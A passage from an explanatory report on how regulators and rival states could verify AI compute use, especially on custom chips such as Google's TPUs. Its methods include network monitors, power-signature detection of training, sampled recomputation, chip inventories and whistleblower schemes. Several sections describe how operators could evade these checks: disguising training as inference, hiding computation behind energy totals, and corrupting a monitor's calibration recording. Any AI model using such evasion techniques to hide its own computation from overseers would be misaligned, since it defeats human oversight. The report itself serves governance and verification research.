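A monitor that needs little knowledge of the accelerator's internals avoids many of these problems. Petrie and Aarne favour using the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. A card from another manufacturer could record which servers exchange data, encrypt the traffic and cut off unauthorised connections. Such a swap is possible, since Amazon has already replaced the usual cards in Nvidia's racks with its own. On an H100, the route to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes a second, one-seventh of the traffic between neighbouring GPUs, so it is easier to encrypt.

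How much traffic a network card can monitor depends on how many chips are linked directly to one another. Training a large model on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks takes many racks, and the traffic between them passes through the cards. A full pod of 9,216 Ironwoods could pass California's threshold within 90 days. Its chips can exchange results over Google's own links, so a monitor on the data-centre network might record little more than training data going in and saved copies of the model coming out.

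To see the rest, a regulator would need monitors inside the pod. Each Ironwood connects to six neighbours, so a full pod has about 27,600 links, all using Google's own technology. A monitor on these links would depend on the chip's design almost as much as a firmware function would. Petrie and Aarne also expect that large cloud companies, which have built their own network equipment and encryption, could adopt such cards only at considerable cost.

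A regulator could instead install its own version of the replaceable management module found in many servers. The module can measure power, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Power sensor readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, and they can show that a machine is under heavy load. In tests where nobody tried to disguise the workload, software distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95% accuracy. No published study gives the error rate for detecting training from power use alone, and each new accelerator would need its own calibration.

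For custom chips, high-bandwidth memory is the most interesting place to put governance mechanisms, because every leading accelerator needs it. Petrie and Aarne note that memory makers are trying to add small processors to their products, and that these could take snapshots of a model's state or recheck a sample of the calculations. Mechanisms in memory from the three main suppliers outside China could then cover nearly all chip designs, though Google would again depend on a component made by another company. Such processors aren't yet a standard part of AI memory, and large customers have started to order customised memory, which may give them a say in what the processors do.

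Any device outside the chip also leaves its owner free to run a cable around it, so someone would have to inspect the wiring.

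## Checking a company that designs, runs and reports on its own chips

To know what happened in a data centre, a regulator needs four kinds of information: what each chip can do, how many chips there are, what ran on them, and proof that the logs are genuine. When an AI developer rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, this information comes from three companies, but when Google trains Gemini on TPUs in its own data centre, all of it comes from Google.

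The regulator can still compare Google's inventory with its workload logs, but a match shows only that Google's records agree with each other. Two pieces of evidence are independent if falsifying both would require help from someone at another organisation who has reasons to refuse.

Governments have mostly not asked for such evidence, whatever the chip. Ansari found in April 2026 that compute rules in the EU and the United States relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Matching records at least exist for Nvidia's chips, and a regulator could ask for them.

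### Nvidia as a witness

One obvious objection is that Nvidia was never a neutral source. It profits from every sale, it sold to Megaspeed until June 2025, and its chief executive denied for years that anyone was smuggling its chips.

Nvidia is not neutral, but its records can still be useful to a regulator. Nvidia wants to sell chips and report the revenue to investors, while a customer with something to hide wants its chip count to look low. Nvidia's sales ledger is therefore good evidence of how many chips Microsoft bought. It is much weaker evidence of where a chip went next, because Nvidia may lose a customer by investigating. When a company designs its own chips, the regulator mainly loses the sales ledger, and foundry records can replace part of it.

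The other reply is that one accountable owner is easier to license, audit and penalise, which is a real advantage. Google has assets that American courts can seize, while a shell company in Malaysia can disappear. But a fine deters a company only in proportion to its chance of getting caught. If a regulator had a one-in-two chance of discovering a false report with matching records, and a one-in-twenty chance without them, the fine would have to be ten times as large without the records to deter equally well.

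Financial audits are of limited help to a compute regulator. Alphabet's auditors test whether the equipment in its accounts exists, mainly because companies are tempted to overstate their assets. A regulator would worry instead about chips that a company left out.

### Counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking the uses of compute that a company declares and looking for uses it doesn't declare. Undeclared work could run in a known data centre or a hidden one. A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever route the inspector checks least well, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

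To search for hidden data centres, a regulator first needs to know how many chips were made. It can work this out from the foundry's and memory makers' invoices, for TPUs as well as GPUs, if it knows how much silicon and memory goes into each product. Google could disclose those amounts, and a laboratory could check them by taking a chip apart. The invoices can't show how the chips were used.

Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre, whatever chips are inside. But they are a poor way to count the chips, as Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 showed. Power readings are also a poor way to count them, especially when the designer hasn't published the chip's power rating.

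On-site inventories are more precise. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to show that nobody has assembled them into a secret cluster. This works best for new chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers them much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. Google's own books may be the only complete record of the TPUs it installed years ago.

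### Reading the power cable

An inspector's own electricity meter might show what the chips are doing, which even an accurate inventory can't. Training leaves a pattern in the electricity a chip draws.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded it running seventeen AI models and twenty-five other workloads. Their software separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. An operator could use software to forge or replay the chip's own activity counters, but couldn't fake the probe's readings that way.

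The researchers also tried to disguise training. The most effective disguise mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference. The software caught only 48–88% of these cases until the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip, which raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises they tested cut training speed by 28–69%.

All of this took place on one H200, and Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown that it works on other hardware. There are hints that it could. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that tells training from inference using ratios and patterns over time instead of power or memory levels, so it isn't tied to one GPU model. But the software reads the chip's own counters, and on a TPU those would come from Google.

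Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids the problem of transferring results between chips. The inspector records the current of the chip it will monitor during permitted work, and software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The method needs no examples of training. On an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training briefly alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

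This method may suit custom chips best, since the inspector doesn't have to know how the chip works. Its weak point is the recording. When Kimpson mixed training into the recordings that set the alarm level, at about 5% of the total, the best-disguised training run no longer triggered the alarm. Permitted work didn't trigger it either, so nothing showed that the monitor had failed. An inspector would have to control the recording and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work. On a TPU, both steps would depend on software that Google wrote.

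### How much work an energy bill can hide

Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could hide behind an honest-looking energy total:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

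On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator can therefore do its declared work with little energy, let the inspector assume that the work took more, and use the difference for hidden computation.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The A100 can do 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, so in the remaining 58% of the time the operator could hide at most 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could have done in 16-bit over the whole period. One constructed schedule would hide at least 0.41 times that 16-bit total. If the inspector can rerun the declared work and observe the conditions under which the chip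 ran, the maximum falls to 0.059 times the total in the most restricted case.

An inspector would need new measurements of this kind for a TPU. Anyone can rent one in Google's cloud, but a tenant can't clamp a meter to it. A customer that has TPUs in its own building could let an inspector measure them, so Google's outside sales put some testable chips beyond its control. Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia don't seem to be available this way, so those companies would have to provide the chips.

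### Recomputing a sample

The inspector can test the workload log by rerunning some of the work it lists. The company declares the model, input and output of each computation, and the inspector repeats a random sample of these computations on chips it trusts.

When an inspector reruns a company's declared computation, the results often differ slightly from the original. A chip adds up many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the total depends on the order of the additions. If the inspector accepts near matches, the company could hide messages in its outputs or process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones.

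Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia GPUs usually give bit-for-bit identical results under the same conditions. The exception was a routine for some models stored in integer formats. To recreate those conditions, an inspector has to know the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, how the work was divided among GPUs and how many requests the chip handled at once. Only the number of requests changes much from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step.

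Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of four Nvidia GPU models on an ordinary processor. It relies on other researchers' work on the order in which those GPUs add numbers, and on complete tables of the GPUs' approximations of functions such as the exponential. One table takes up four gigabytes. Nobody seems to have published the same information for a TPU, though renting one might be enough to work it out. An inspector who has TPUs of the same model could do without this information, because Cankaya found that different GPUs of one model give exactly the same results.

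Recomputation can't find work that the company left out of the log. To detect such work, the inspector uses compute accounting, which compares the total verified work with the most the site could have done. If the two match, the site had no capacity left for a secret training run. Petrie and colleagues point out that idle time has to be verified too.

The computation a company declares may not match what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A company could also declare a slow program, run a faster one and use the time saved for undeclared work. Many engineers outside Nvidia could tell an inspector how fast a well-written program runs on an H100, but for a chip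 that only one company uses, the inspector would have to ask that company.

### Staff who report violations

Employees can report things that meters cannot detect, such as an instruction to leave a cluster out of the company's records. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work in their six layers of verification, alongside on-chip functions, network monitors and physical sensors. Whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

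The type of chip makes little technical difference here, but it affects who employs the people who could notice a deception. At a company that designs and runs its own chips, the chip designers, data-centre staff and model developers who could each notice part of it all work for the same employer. With merchant chips, someone at a supplier can report a customer without risking their job in the same way.

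The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report export violations. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed the bill by Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner and sent it to the House of Representatives. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law by then.

Under the bill, a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. On a $1 billion penalty, the figure Reuters mentioned for TSMC, that would be $100 million to $300 million. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform and would need to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for making lawful reports.

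An engineer could claim a reward for reporting that Google was renting too many TPUs in Singapore to a Chinese company, but not for reporting that it had understated the size of a training run in Iowa, because the Iowa case would involve no export.

### A site of 100,000 custom chips

Suppose an agreement allows Google to use a site with 100,000 Ironwood TPUs for inference only, and an inspector has to confirm this every 90 days. The inspector wants to rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, one Ironwood does about 1.4 × 10²² operations in 90 days, so about 7,000 chips could complete the run. The inspector therefore has to notice if 7% of the site's chips are being used for training.

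| Question | Document or measurement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips did the site receive? | Packaging output, memory deliveries, shipping records | TSMC, memory makers, carriers |
| How many are there now? | List of serial numbers; count of randomly chosen racks | Google; inspectors |
| How much power can the site draw? | Grid contract and substation readings | Electricity company |
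| What does Google say ran? | Log of models, inputs, outputs, batch sizes, chips and times | Google |
| Did that inference take place? | Recomputed random sample | Inspectors, on chips they hold |
| Did anything else run? | Power readings for each pod; probes on some chips | Inspectors' own meters |
| Did the outputs train a model elsewhere? | Records of outgoing data; interviews | Network monitors; Google's staff |

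Inspectors have to choose serial numbers from Google's list and look for the chips, to see whether any are missing. They also have to choose racks on the floor and check that the serial numbers of the chips in them are on the list, which shows whether Google has installed chips that it didn't declare.

Google would then hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log before learning which entries the inspector will check, so that it can't rewrite them. If 7% of the declared work never took place, a random sample of 42 entries, weighted by the compute each one used, would include a false entry 95% of the time. Checking the sample is the cheapest part of the inspection, provided the inspector has TPUs or a way to reproduce their results.

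Finding undeclared training is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter on the electricity supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a rhythm. The software follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity bill can't show the rhythm.

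A meter for the whole site might miss the hidden run, which would use only about 7% of the power. In the paper's simulations, training usually made up 90% of the AI load and never less than 20%. But the site would consist of about eleven pods of up to 9,216 chips, and the run's 7,000 chips would take up three-quarters of one. With a meter on each pod, the run should stand out. If Google spread it over all eleven pods, the chips would have to exchange results over the ordinary network, where a monitor could record the traffic.

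In the simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. The strongest disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per meter per day, eleven meters would produce about four false alarms a year.

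No one has confirmed these results in a real data centre. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm completely, and other equipment with a regular cycle could trigger a false alarm. Training that doesn't synchronise thousands of chips would go undetected.

Probes on individual chips would be a useful addition, but only in small numbers. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100 probes would raise about eleven false alarms an hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls for an explanation but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause.

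The energy total couldn't rule out hidden computation above the threshold. Even if the A100's best figure, 0.059, applied to TPUs, about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, could be hidden at this site over 90 days.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts that a model learns from is inference, so the site could do much of the computing needed to train a new model without updating any weights. A power meter would not detect this, because the site would be running inference, as Google declared. The inspector would have to find out where the outputs went.

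With good access, an inspector could probably rule out a run that filled most of a pod. A scattered run, or one that mostly generated data, would be much harder to rule out. Most measurements so far have involved Nvidia GPUs, and O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs as an open problem for checks built into hardware too.

### Audits in 2026

Companies and governments promised several outside checks in 2026. The checks' value for compute governance depends mainly on whether the outsider is allowed to see an inventory or install a meter.

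NDTV Profit and the Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Google and Meta have large custom-chip programmes, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and the reported terms don't mention chips. An auditor could still ask Google for its TPU inventory, but Google could refuse.

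Embedded evaluators might see more. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. But both companies rely heavily on chips that other companies operate, so an evaluator there would mostly see a customer's records. An evaluator at Anthropic could check Google by comparing Anthropic's use of rented TPUs with Google's bills. Evaluators could not examine the TPUs that Google keeps for Gemini unless Google made a similar pledge.

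An audit under Illinois's SB 315 would cover a developer's chips only if the auditor could demand chip inventories and power readings. Otherwise, the developer could pass an audit of its safety policies without anyone counting its chips. A registry of auditors, as in California, can help establish who is qualified, but it doesn't give them access to a data centre.

### Between rival states

China would almost certainly not accept Google's signed statement about a TPU without other evidence, and the United States would not accept Huawei's about an Ascend chip. Each side would suspect that the other's government had ordered the company to design the chip to report falsely. Baker and colleagues list untrusted chip suppliers as one of the severe problems with verification that relies on the chip itself.

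Whether a chip is custom or merchant matters less when states check each other. Nvidia is an American company, like Google, and the Chinese government has already summoned it over alleged backdoors. A Chinese inspector would have no reason to trust Nvidia's keys more than Google's.

China has many Nvidia chips. Its laboratories can take them apart, measure their power use and check how they round numbers, so Chinese inspectors could arrive at an American site with their own reference data for an H100. But China presumably has few or no TPUs, and Google would need an export licence to supply them from the US government, whose compliance the inspectors would be checking. The US has the same problem with Chinese chips, though TechInsights obtained and dismantled an Ascend 910B.

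Baker and colleagues suggest ways for rivals to check each other without trusting each other's chips. Both sides could use the same simple monitoring devices, examine the design together and take apart a random sample. They could also recompute workloads on a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and guard the cluster's chips, while the host controlled what information left the room. For TPU workloads, the inspectors would have to use other chips and accept results that nearly match, or pick TPUs at random from Google's racks and guard them from then on. Kimpson sees a similar difficulty in checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

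Barnett describes two fallbacks for states that don't trust any of these methods. They could give each other full visibility into what their chips run, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching off works equally well for a TPU, an H100 and an Ascend, because inspectors can check that a chip has no power without understanding how it works. But the chips produce no economic value while they are off. Neither fallback would reveal a secret site, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

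Diplomacy has not come close to this level of detail. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* raised the speed of AI development for discussion, and Amodei's proposals included global cooperation. After President Trump met President Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcements, as reported, did not include inspections. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available tools for the two governments to start with. They expect that states could evade checks built into chips or placed beside them until much more research has been done.
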